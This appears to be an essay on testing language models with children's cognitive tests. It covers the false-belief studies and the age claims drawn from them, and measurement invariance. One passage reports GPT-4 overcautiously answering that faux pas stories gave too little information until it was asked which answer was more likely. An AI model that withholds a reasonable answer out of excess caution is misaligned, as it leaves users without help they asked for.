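Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the unexpected-transfer task in 1983. *Three-year-olds' theories of mind in actions and words* describes its best-known form, in which Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out to play. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. A child who considers only what Sally wants and where the marble really is will choose the box. To choose the basket, the child has to take Sally's mistaken belief into account.

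Experimenters usually add two control questions, asking where the marble is now and where Sally put it at the start. A child who gets either wrong hasn't followed the story, so experimenters can learn little from the child's answer about where Sally will look.

In the unexpected-contents task, a child looks into a familiar container and finds something unexpected inside. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* gives the example of a key in an M&M's box. The experimenter then asks what someone who has never looked inside would think is in the box. The right answer is M&M's, even though the child knows the box contains a key.

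Children typically pass these tasks between the ages of 4 and 4½. According to *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief*, three-year-olds don't answer at random but tend to say that Sally will look where the object really is, as if their own knowledge interfered. In *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, three-year-olds who did not know where the object was did as well as older preschoolers. In violation-of-expectation tests, even 15-month-olds seem to expect people to act on false beliefs. The usual age of four therefore applies to one kind of test, and other kinds give younger ages.

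### How a score became an age

For the first version of *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) had research assistants who did not know the study's purpose write 20 stories of each type. This made it less likely that models had seen the stories in training. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. The model had to complete sentences about what she sees when she opens the bag, what she believes is in it, and what she loves eating, given that she is delighted to have found the bag. The first sentence tests whether the model has followed the facts.

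GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) gave "popcorn" a probability of 100% as the contents and "chocolate" 99% as Sam's belief. Every story also had a version with the two words swapped, and a model solved a task only if it completed all six sentences across both versions correctly. GPT-3.5 solved all 20 transfer tasks and 17 of the 20 contents tasks, or 93% of the 40 tasks. Kosinski also scrambled the words of two stories 10,000 times each. GPT-3.5 gave the right set of answers for only 3% and 11% of the scrambled versions, so its answers did not depend only on which words appeared.

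Kosinski converted the scores into ages by comparing them with children's results on a false-belief task in a 2012 study by Candida Peterson and colleagues. Five-year-olds in that study averaged 43%. GPT-3.5's 93% was at the level of nine-year-olds.

In all 40 stories, the character was mistaken. A model that had learned only that people in such stories are always wrong would have got every belief question right. A revised version of *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) therefore added to each task three stories in which the character's belief is true. In one task, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. In the added stories, John watches the move, or Mark phones to tell him about it, or Mark puts the cat back in the basket. Each task now had four stories and a reversed version of each. Each of these eight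 had two sentences to finish, and a model had to get all 16 right.

The table follows GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the versions, ending with the journal article, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024).

| Version | GPT-3.5 | Age claimed | GPT-4 | Age claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 93% | 9 | – | – |
| March 2023 | 90% | 7 | 95% | – |
| August 2023 | 35% | 3 | 90% | 7 |
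| Journal, 2024 | 20% | Under 3 | 75% | 6 |

The age assigned to GPT-3.5 fell by two years between February and March, although its score fell by only three points. This happened because Kosinski replaced the children's figures from the 2012 study with averages from an analysis of 178 studies. The later falls in age came from the model's own lower scores. Rewording the stories cut its score from 90% to 60%, and the true-belief stories cut it to 20%. So GPT-3.5 had often treated the character as mistaken when the character was right. GPT-4 made this mistake much less often.

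The stricter rule also made the comparison with children unfair to the models. If errors are independent, a model that solves 75% of the tasks must get

0.75^(1/16) ≈ 98%

of single sentences right, and even a score of 20% requires about 90%. Children's averages come from ordinary testing, in which each story has one belief question and perhaps a control or two. A six-year-old who got 90% of single questions right would solve fewer than one in five of Kosinski's tasks. Kosinski notes that the rule is stricter than the usual one for people, but still compares the scores with children's averages.

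The age also depends on the type of story. GPT-4 solved 90% of the contents tasks, which involve misleading labels, and 60% of the transfer tasks, which involve moved objects. In the February version, children's scores rise by about 12 points a year, from 43% at five to roughly 93% at nine. On that scale, GPT-4 would be nearly nine on the contents tasks and between six and seven on the transfer tasks. Kosinski gives a margin of 66% to 84% for GPT-4's overall score, which spans about a year and a half on the same scale.

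### Small alterations to the stories

Within weeks of the first version of Kosinski's study, Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard University, tested GPT-3.5 on eight altered stories in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He took one story of each type from the study and either changed a detail so that the character would no longer be mistaken or asked about a character who wasn't. In one altered story, the bag is transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that she believes the bag is full of chocolate.

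De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested newer models on the same alterations. They wrote new stories, two for each of seven alterations, because later models might have been trained on Ullman's stories. Four of the models (GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini) were reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. A right answer with a sound explanation earned full marks, and a nearly right answer earned half marks.

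| Alteration | GPT-3.5, 2023: probability of the right answer | Reasoning models, 2026: average mark |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 0% | 94% |
| Sam can't read | 0% | 81% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her what is in the bag | 2% | 94% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 10% | 88% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | 0% | 13% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 0% | 0% |
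| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 0% | 100% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 1% | – |

The newer models now handle most of the alterations correctly. Reasoning accounts for part of the improvement. Claude averaged 71% over the 14 stories with reasoning turned on and 50% with it off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the label, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, without giving them a new kind of social understanding.

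Reasoning models still fail on two of the alterations. They understood that Sam can see through a transparent bag but not that John can see through a transparent box, so they don't simply lack the idea of transparency. In the other story, which uses "on" instead of "in", Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is at school. In its reasoning summary, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers think that models need to picture the room to see that the flower would be in plain view. Claude's summary suggests a simpler explanation, that the story resembled a famous one and Claude gave the famous answer. However, the researchers point out that written reasoning doesn't always reveal how a model reached its answer. The expected answer is also open to question, because Adu might well go straight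 to where he left the flower. The study reports no human answers to the new stories.

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find the step that models miss. They concluded that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Henry Wellman and David Liu found in 2004 that before most preschoolers can pass a false-belief task, they understand that a person who hasn't looked in a drawer doesn't know what is inside. A model that passes the false-belief task but misses what a character can plainly see reverses the order in which most children develop these abilities. This is a small example of the weak version of Moravec's paradox within theory of mind, and it fits the models' low scores on the "Percept" tasks in CogToM.

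Some reasoning models show the opposite of the youngest children's mistake. De Haan and colleagues reprint results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a benchmark of Sally–Anne stories, some with a false belief and some with a true one:

| Model | False-belief stories | True-belief stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
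| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini became almost perfect on false-belief stories and much worse on true-belief ones, while its average hardly changed. It had become more likely to answer that the character was mistaken, but no better at telling when that was the case. A test with only false-belief stories would have shown a 37-point improvement. The larger o1 model didn't follow this pattern, and its true-belief score rose from 37% to 49% with more reasoning.

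### What a failed variant proves

Ullman argues that one instructive failure should outweigh many successes. If a machine answers 100 small multiplications correctly but can't do 213 × 261, nobody should conclude that it is over 99% of the way to multiplying, because it has probably memorised the small ones. Similarly, a system that understood beliefs would not fail a test of them because the bag was transparent.

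Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks and that a handful of failures doesn't show how often a model fails. He added that a test-taker can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Underprivileged children once missed an intelligence-test question because they did not know the word "regatta", and GPT-3.5 may have failed the task with the transparent bag because it didn't understand transparency.

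Kosinski was right to want a larger sample, but the larger sample supported Ullman about GPT-3.5. The true-belief stories in Kosinski's revised study use the same idea as several of Ullman's alterations, and including them cut the model's score by two thirds. Ullman's method also had weaknesses. He first reported that the transparent bag also changed GPT-3.5's answer about what Sam loves eating, then traced the change to an extra space before a sentence. Without the space, the model correctly favoured popcorn, at 58%. If one space can change an answer, a single run of a single story is weak evidence of success or failure.

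Children also fail some variants of the false-belief task. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, examine why children begin to fail the true-belief controls once they pass the false-belief task. One explanation is that four-year-olds don't yet reason about beliefs but follow a simpler rule, that people who can see what is happening will act successfully and people who can't will fail. This rule gives the right answer in the false-belief task but the wrong one when a character leaves the room and comes back to find everything where she left it. The other explanation is that children do understand beliefs but are confused by a question so easy that it seems pointless.

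Adults aren't immune either. James Strachan and colleagues gave versions of Ullman's alterations to 757 people, who failed about half of them.

Many five-year-olds and adults also fail variants of the test, so failing one doesn't by itself show that someone has no theory of mind. But this does little to support the claims about models. Psychologists take children's failures on true-belief stories as a reason to doubt that four-year-olds pass Sally's story by reasoning about beliefs, and the same doubt applies to a model that passes Sally's story but fails true-belief stories. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) call for the kind of evidence that researchers on animal minds require, with further controls for simpler explanations such as learned associations.

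A claim about age is also easier to refute than a claim about having the ability at all. One story that nearly all nine-year-olds understand and the model doesn't is enough to show that the model lacks a nine-year-old's theory of mind. The story in which Sam wrote the label herself is a likely candidate, since few nine-year-olds would think her own label could fool her. But Ullman didn't give his stories to children, so this is only a reasonable guess.

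### Wider tests against children and adults

Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, compared 11 models with children aged 7 to 10 on the same tests, instead of relying on averages from other studies. They rewrote the standard stories so that models could not rely on having seen them, and asked open questions as well as yes-or-no ones. Besides the Sally–Anne task, they used a version about what one character thinks another believes, and two harder tests. In the Strange Stories test, the child explains why a character said something untrue, for example as a joke, a white lie or a double bluff. In the Imposing Memory test, the child judges statements about what characters think other characters think, such as whether Ama thought that Matthias believed that Hannah liked him. Other questions on that test check only memory for the facts.

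Models that had learned only to predict text mostly failed. OpenAI's models with further training to follow instructions did best and often beat the children. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that this further training helps because it rewards answers that take the other person and the context into account.

By January 2026 the tests had become too easy. De Haan and colleagues, who included van Duijn, found that GPT-5, Claude and R1 got full marks on both Sally–Anne versions. GPT-5 lost marks on only one answer across all the tests from 2023. Two of the other models each lost half a mark on a story in which a boy spills flour all over the kitchen and his father remarks on how clean the room is. Both considered sarcasm but decided that the father hadn't noticed the mess yet.

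*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison with adults. It compared OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's LLaMA2 models, each tested repeatedly, with 1,907 people on false beliefs, irony, hints, misdirection and faux pas. Both people and models got nearly all the false-belief questions right. GPT-4 also matched or beat people on hints and misdirection, but it did badly on faux pas, the only test on which LLaMA2 beat people.

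In a faux pas story, someone says something hurtful without knowing it. For example, Lisa visits a friend who has just put up new curtains, and tells her they are horrible and she should replace them. The test-taker has to say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 recognised that the remark was hurtful, but tended to answer that the story didn't give enough information to say what Lisa knew.

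Strachan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was being too cautious, so they asked whether it was more *likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then chose the right answer. They also rewrote the stories so that the speaker sometimes clearly did know. LLaMA2 still answered that the speaker didn't, so its high score on the original test came from a tendency to give that answer, which happened to be correct there.

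Both results are evidence against inferring ability directly from a score. GPT-4 scored low on faux pas although it could make the inference, while LLaMA2 scored higher than people but apparently couldn't. If the researchers had converted the faux pas scores into ages, LLaMA2 would have been assigned a higher age than GPT-4.

### Predicting a move and making one

The questions in all these tests are about what a character thinks or will do. A child also uses this understanding to decide what to do herself, such as where to hide a toy from a brother who didn't see her pick it up.

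Riemer and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others' behaviour "literal" theory of mind, and the ability to choose a suitable response to it "functional" theory of mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the difference with a player who plays scissors after correctly predicting that the opponent will play rock. If the opponent always plays rock, a model that predicts this every time but picks its own moves at random will, on average, win only as many games as it loses. Riemer and colleagues found that leading open-source models could predict such simple opponents well and still respond to them poorly.

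*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap without using a game. In one of its short stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the checkout. The researchers asked whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report it, and whether paying would be reasonable. GPT-4o correctly answered about 96% of the questions about knowledge, about half of those about behaviour and only about 15% of those about reasonableness. It could say that Mary doesn't know about the mould, then judge her as though she did. Leading models scored highly on all three when the researchers reminded them of their answer about Mary's knowledge and prompted them to reason step by step. This suggests that the models had the necessary abilities but failed to combine them without help.

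According to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), some people with certain clinical conditions show the same split: they identify others' beliefs correctly but don't use them to predict what others will do. Newer tests therefore score the two skills separately. *DialToM* (2026), for instance, has one set of questions about what the speakers in a conversation think and feel, and another about where the conversation will go next.

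The models with the clearest gap date from 2024, and reasoning models now do much of what Gu and colleagues had to prompt for, without being prompted. AI that can out-persuade debate champions must also be adapting its words to its listeners to some extent. But good arguments alone can persuade people, so persuasion is weaker evidence of theory of mind than a task that a player can win only by working out what the other person believes.

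### What the ages meant

In February 2023, Kosinski wrote that GPT-3.5 performed like a nine-year-old. His results showed only that GPT-3.5 had solved about the same share of 40 short stories as nine-year-olds had solved on a different false-belief task. The age was unreliable. It fell from nine to seven when Kosinski changed the comparison figures for children, and from seven to under three when he reworded the stories and the same model also had to recognise true beliefs.

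Readers naturally take an age label to mean more than a result on a particular test. A parent who hears that a child has the social understanding of a nine-year-old expects the child to keep a secret, spot a white lie and notice what someone else can see. *Making sense of transformer success*, a paper from April 2025, still puts GPT-3.5 at the level of a three-year-old and GPT-4 at the level of a seven-year-old. Both ages come from the August 2023 version of a study, and the journal article had replaced them six months before the April 2025 paper appeared.

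Part of the dispute is about what counts as matching children. Hu, Sosa and Ullman argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) that some researchers ask whether models behave as people do, while others ask whether they reach their answers by the same kind of process. The age claims fail even the easier standard of matching behavior, because GPT-3.5 gave the same answers as nine-year-olds to the original stories but, as far as anyone can tell, not to slightly different ones.

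Comparisons between models are more reliable. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 on the same stories under the same rule, and the reasoning models of 2026 handle most of the alterations that GPT-3.5 got wrong. Children's ages can no longer describe this progress, because the best models now make no mistakes on the Sally–Anne task, like most older children and adults. Kosinski's method would give these models an age of at least nine, yet they may still predict that John will search an empty glass chest when the cat is in a clear plastic box beside it.

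## Do tests made for children measure the same thing in a language model?

The ages Kosinski gave language models shifted with the wording of a few dozen stories. Even with perfect stories, an age would still rest on the assumption that a test written for children works the same way on a language model. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where it may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

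A model that adds two fractions correctly has done something a pupil also does. But people infer other things from a pupil's score, and those inferences may not hold for the model.

### What test designers can assume about a child

Psychologists can rely on several facts about children that don't hold for language models.

| With a child | With a language model | Likely effect on the model's score |
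|---|---|---|
| The child has never read about the test | Its training text may include the questions, the answers and papers about both | Too high |
| Some failures come from poor attention or from not following the question | Large models follow most questions easily, but small ones can stumble over the format | Too low for small models |
| The child watches a scene or handles objects | Researchers often describe the scene in words | Usually too high |
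| The scores of other children show what is normal for each age | No comparable group of models exists | Either way |

A three-year-old who understands a story may still fail a test about it because the question is long or her attention wanders, so psychologists try to remove such demands from their tests. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) applies this idea to machines. It compares, for example, asking a model to judge a sentence with measuring the probability the model assigned to it. The gap in performance between harder and easier methods was larger for less capable models, so a small model's failure may be weak evidence about what it has learned.

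Large models have the opposite problem. If a verbal task is hard for three-year-olds partly because they are still learning to talk, a fluent model avoids that difficulty, so its success is weaker evidence of the skill being tested than a child's would be.

Putting a scene into words also usually makes a test easier. An infant who watches a car go behind a curtain has to pick out the car and keep track of it, but in a written description the car and the curtain are already identified. Occasionally the description is harder to follow. Most people, for example, would rather watch two gears turn than read about them.

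### Finding contamination

Gopnik and a colleague made up the word "blicket" for objects that set off a machine, so that no child could know it beforehand. When researchers at Berkeley and Google gave the task to LaMDA, a Google language model, its answers included references to published blicket papers, an unusually obvious sign of contamination from its training data.

Developers can search the training data for the test questions. For its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI took short strings of characters from exam questions and looked for exact matches. This method misses translations and paraphrases. Outsiders usually can't search the training data because companies don't publish it.

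Outsiders can write new questions and compare scores. Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the published questions and would get a share p of the others right. Its score on the published questions is then c + (1 − c)p, and its score on equally hard new ones is p. If the scores are 90% and 60%,

c = (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75,

so the model has memorised three quarters of the published questions.

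The calculation fails if the new questions are harder, so people have to answer them too. Melanie Mitchell describes such a comparison in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on a talk she gave in 2025. In the original puzzles, the task was, for example, to change *pqrs* in the same way that *abc* changes to *abd*. Mitchell and Martha Lewis reordered the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. People did about as well on the new versions as on the originals, but the GPT models tested did substantially worse.

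A reworded question still resembles the original. Mitchell uses Subbarao Kambhampati's term "approximate retrieval" for answers that a model pieces together from similar questions in its training data. A model trained on hundreds of retellings of the Sally–Anne story may recognise it with new names and a new toy. In that case p is also inflated, and the comparison underestimates how much the training data helped.

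### Do the items keep their order?

Measurement invariance is the condition that a test measures the same ability in the same way in two groups. Sühr and colleagues give the standard definition. If X is a person's answers, ξ the ability and g the group, then

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where F is the distribution of answers. Two people with equal ability must have the same chance of giving any set of answers, whichever group they belong to. A wordy mathematics question breaks the rule if pupils who are still learning English miss it more often than native speakers who are equally good at mathematics.

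Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers often fit the Rasch model to each group separately and compare the difficulties it gives the items. Each fit sets its own zero point, so only the relative difficulties matter. In this invented example, higher numbers mean harder items:

| Item | Children | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in a picture | −2 | 2 |
| Addition | −1 | −2 |
| Multiplication | 1 | −1 |
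| Fractions | 2 | 1 |

The correlation between the columns is −0.1, but it rises to 0.93 without the counting item. Testers say that such an item shows differential item functioning, and they normally remove it before comparing the groups.

Total scores can't show whether a test measures the same thing in a language model as in children, because two groups can have the same totals but find different questions hard. He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric Alignment*, took 150 pupils' answers to 50 mathematics questions and shuffled each pupil's right and wrong answers among the questions. Every pupil kept the same total, but the questions' difficulties before and after shuffling had a correlation of only 0.07.

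A high correlation is only a partial check. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns against comparing the average scores of people and models until a stricter condition holds, roughly that people and models of equal ability score equally on each item.

### What the comparisons found

He-Yueya and colleagues also asked models to play particular people, such as an 11-year-old girl, and compared how hard each item was for the simulated and real groups. The mathematics questions came from a British learning platform whose pupils were mostly 11 or 12. For toddlers, the data were parents' reports of which words their children could say at 16 to 30 months.

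| Correlation of item difficulties | Two groups of people | Random answers | Best model and prompt | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Toddlers' first words | 0.97 | −0.09 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Spanish vocabulary for learners | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

The "best" column makes the models look better than they typically are, because it takes the highest result from several models and prompts. Smaller models often matched people better than larger ones, perhaps because it is difficult to make a capable model make the same mistakes as people.

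In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) gave 18 models questions from the US national assessment for grades 4, 8 and 12, plus a set of English reading questions, without asking the models to role-play. They checked whether the models gave the right answer a higher probability when more pupils had got it right. The match was best on the easiest English reading level, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.56, and generally weak elsewhere. In fourth-grade history, some models gave the right answer a higher probability on questions that pupils found *harder*. A few odd results will occur by chance in so many comparisons, but the pupils' own answers followed the expected difficulties almost perfectly.

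Older models didn't always do badly. *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.61 on questions about quantifiers, words like "all" and "some". Whether the same questions are hard for people and models therefore seems to depend on the material.

Language models' scores on personality questionnaires can reflect answering habits rather than personality, and children's tests can have the same problem. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), a 2023 study found that three models tended to agree both with a statement and with its opposite. A model that agreed with everything would average in the middle of the scale, like an ordinary person. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) attributes 81%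 to 90% of the differences between 56 models to favouring one end of the scale or one labelled option, compared with 9% to 16% for people. In a multiple-choice test for children, the equivalent habit is favouring one answer position, which is why LEVANTE-bench shuffled the answers.

A model can also score consistently on a test without the score reflecting how it behaves. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores were moderately stable when the wording changed, but Sühr and colleagues report that the scores didn't match the models' behaviour in practical tasks.

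*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects that these checks prove little, because even groups of people from different cultures often fail them. This is a fair warning about the table above, because He-Yueya and colleagues drew both of their human groups from the same source. Their 0.93 is therefore a best case, and comparing pupils from two different countries might give a lower figure. But the objection doesn't justify the age labels, because a test that needs checking before anyone compares French and Korean children also needs checking before anyone compares children with software.

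### Twelve experiments in words

Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Machines and Children*, turned 12 well-known experiments into text for LaMDA. Google had not trained LaMDA by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the researchers saw as an advantage because such training might have removed the mistakes the experiments are meant to reveal. They changed names, objects and colours, so Sally and Anne became Rose and Eliza, and blickets became "Zerpdas".

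LaMDA did each task ten times. Raters scored the answers from 0, for failing a control question or answering irrelevantly, to 5, for doing as well as a child.

| Domain | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Social and moral understanding | Preferring a character who helps to one who hinders | 4.33 |
| Perception | Knowing that a car behind a curtain still exists | 2.91 |
| Theory of mind | The Sally–Anne story | 2.86 |
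| Causal reasoning | Working out which objects set off a machine | 1.34 |

On perception tasks, LaMDA scored 3.92 on the hidden car and 1.64 on keeping count of birds that flew behind a curtain, although psychologists have reported both abilities in five-month-olds. It scored 3.74 on the Sally–Anne task, which children pass years later. Kosoy and colleagues conclude that LaMDA's abilities did not follow the order of human development, and suggest that social knowledge can be learned from language, while discovering causes takes real exploration.

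The bird-counting result is a small example of the weak version of Moravec's paradox, but converting the tasks to text may have created some of the pattern. The original helper experiment measured which puppet the babies reached for. LaMDA only had to say which character it would rather engage with, and almost any text about helping and hindering makes the answer obvious. It got a perfect 5 only on this task.

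The finding about babies is in doubt. Mitchell recounts that in 2012 a second group noticed that the puppet bounced happily only in the helping scenes, and that infants seemed to prefer the bouncing. A 2024 replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for helpers. LaMDA may therefore have earned its best score by matching a preference that babies don't have.

### An agent told to act its age

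Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, kept more of the original format. Their benchmark, ChildAgentEval, has ten subtests modelled on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, including defining words, repeating digits, copying block patterns and matching symbols against the clock. An agent works through them in a web browser. The researchers told each agent to act as a child of 7, 10, 13 or 16, then converted its points into scores for that age. They report distances from the average for the age. On the familiar IQ scale, where 100 is average and 15 points is one standard deviation, GPT-5.4 got:

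| Age it was told to act | Share of points | Overall | Verbal | Working memory | Visual reasoning | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 53% | 131 | 180 | 180 | 70 | 79 |
| 10 | 49% | 120 | 174 | 180 | 56 | 65 |
| 13 | 46% | 102 | 144 | 171 | 52 | 52 |
| 16 | 52% | 103 | 137 | 167 | 52 | 68 |

The share of points hardly changed with the assigned age, and was lowest at 13. GPT-5.4 still repeated every string of digits correctly when told to be seven. Li and colleagues likewise found that models asked to play weak students on exam questions largely kept their ability.

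GPT-5.4's overall score fell from 131 to 103 mainly because the researchers compared similar performances with those of older and older children. Neither 13 nor 16 describes the model, though either could be chosen as the age at which it is average. Only about one 16-year-old in 1,500 would score as low as 52 in visual reasoning, and very few of those would also score 167 in working memory.

The extreme scores are hardly measurements, because only about one child in 20 million would score 180 or higher, and the American norms for the scale's fourth edition are based on about 200 children for each year of age.

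Shen and colleagues also wrote their own web tasks because the real questions are protected, but they used the official norms to convert the results. The conversion is valid only if children would find the web tasks exactly as hard as the originals, which wasn't tested with any children.

Some subtests measure something different in a language model than in a child. Children find it hard to repeat digits because their short-term memory is limited. Shen and colleagues link the models' perfect results to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The speed tests count correct answers within a time limit, so a slow connection to the company's servers could lower a model's score.

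The researchers then built a stricter version that limited an agent's vocabulary, memory and steps of reasoning, using rules drawn from recordings and writings of children aged 6 to 17. GPT-5.4's share of points now rose with age, from 41% to 50%, and the other three commercial models also trended upward. But the increase came mostly from the verbal tests. GPT-5.4's memory stayed almost perfect, and its visual reasoning hardly changed. Two models with public weights showed no clear trend.

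Under ordinary prompting, scores stay flat whatever age the agent is told to act, so an agent told to act seven is not a useful stand-in for a seven-year-old. Scores rise with age under the rules, but that isn't evidence of a developmental stage, because the researchers wrote the stages into the instructions. Neither set of scores indicates the model's own age.

### Frank's ground rules

In April 2023, as claims about models' mental abilities were multiplying, Stanford developmental psychologist Frank (2023) posted rules on Twitter for testing such claims. Researchers should use dozens of questions and dozens of answers rather than one screenshot, and vary the prompt and the task. They should explain why the task measures the ability they name, and include a control condition that differs only in whether it requires that ability. After suggestions from readers, Frank added that questions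 should be new to the model and that researchers should vary the model's settings.

Frank (2023), in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, argues that the methods of developmental psychology can help researchers work out what produces a model's answers. Psychologists have long had to do the same with children who can't explain themselves.

The rules would have prevented many of the bad claims in this field. Using new questions avoids the blicket problem, at least in its crude form. Testing each ability with several tasks would have exposed the gap between LaMDA's results on the hidden car and on the birds.

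Controls are harder to get right for models, because a control that works for children may miss a model's shortcut. GPT-3.5 passed the usual checks on false-belief stories, and only Kosinski's true-belief stories showed that it tended to treat characters as mistaken even when their beliefs were true. Researchers have to guess which shortcuts a model might take, and a model trained on billions of documents has more of them available than a four-year-old does.

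Another check is to ask for the reasoning. Mitchell's group gave reasoning models and people simple grid puzzles and asked them to state the rule behind each answer. When people got the grid right, they gave the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. Otherwise, the models' rule was wrong or fitted the examples in a way the designers hadn't intended. A model's stated rule isn't always the one it used, so this check raises doubts about how a model reached its answer more easily than it removes them.

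Following all of Frank's rules is not enough to assign a model an age, because the rules don't ask researchers to give the new questions to children. Without children's scores, there is nothing to compare the model's scores with. KiVA and LEVANTE-bench did test children on the same tasks as the models. Frank's rules were meant for claims that a model has an ability, and they are mostly sufficient for that.

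### Using the tests to find faults

Tests made for children remain useful for language models if the scores aren't converted to ages. Developmental psychologists often give two versions of a task that differ in one respect, and the difference between a model's scores on them can point to a specific weakness, even if the scores don't mean the same thing as they do for a child.

In the LaMDA study's gear experiment, for example, LaMDA averaged 3.42 out of 5 when gear A pushed gear B, but 2.02 when the two gears pushed each other. Children in the original study were equally willing to infer either arrangement from what they saw. Kosoy and colleagues think LaMDA relied on the kinds of cause that are most common in text instead of the evidence in front of it. This explanation is precise enough to test on a later model or to correct for in training. The second version is also more complicated to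 describe, which could also explain the lower score. A third version with an equally complicated description and an ordinary cause would separate the two explanations.

Sühr and colleagues would prefer that researchers design tests for machines from the start, based on abilities defined for machines. They accept using existing benchmarks to rank models, as long as nobody treats the ranking as a measure of human-like intelligence. Using children's tests to find a model's faults is compatible with that position, since it doesn't require claiming that the tests measure the same ability in children and models.

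Items that work differently for children and models are also worth studying. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* applies the testers' method for detecting biased questions to human learners and six chatbots, partly to find out which features make a problem unusually easy or hard for AI. A tester who wanted one fair mathematics score for children and models would drop the counting question in the invented example, but someone studying Moravec's paradox would keep it.
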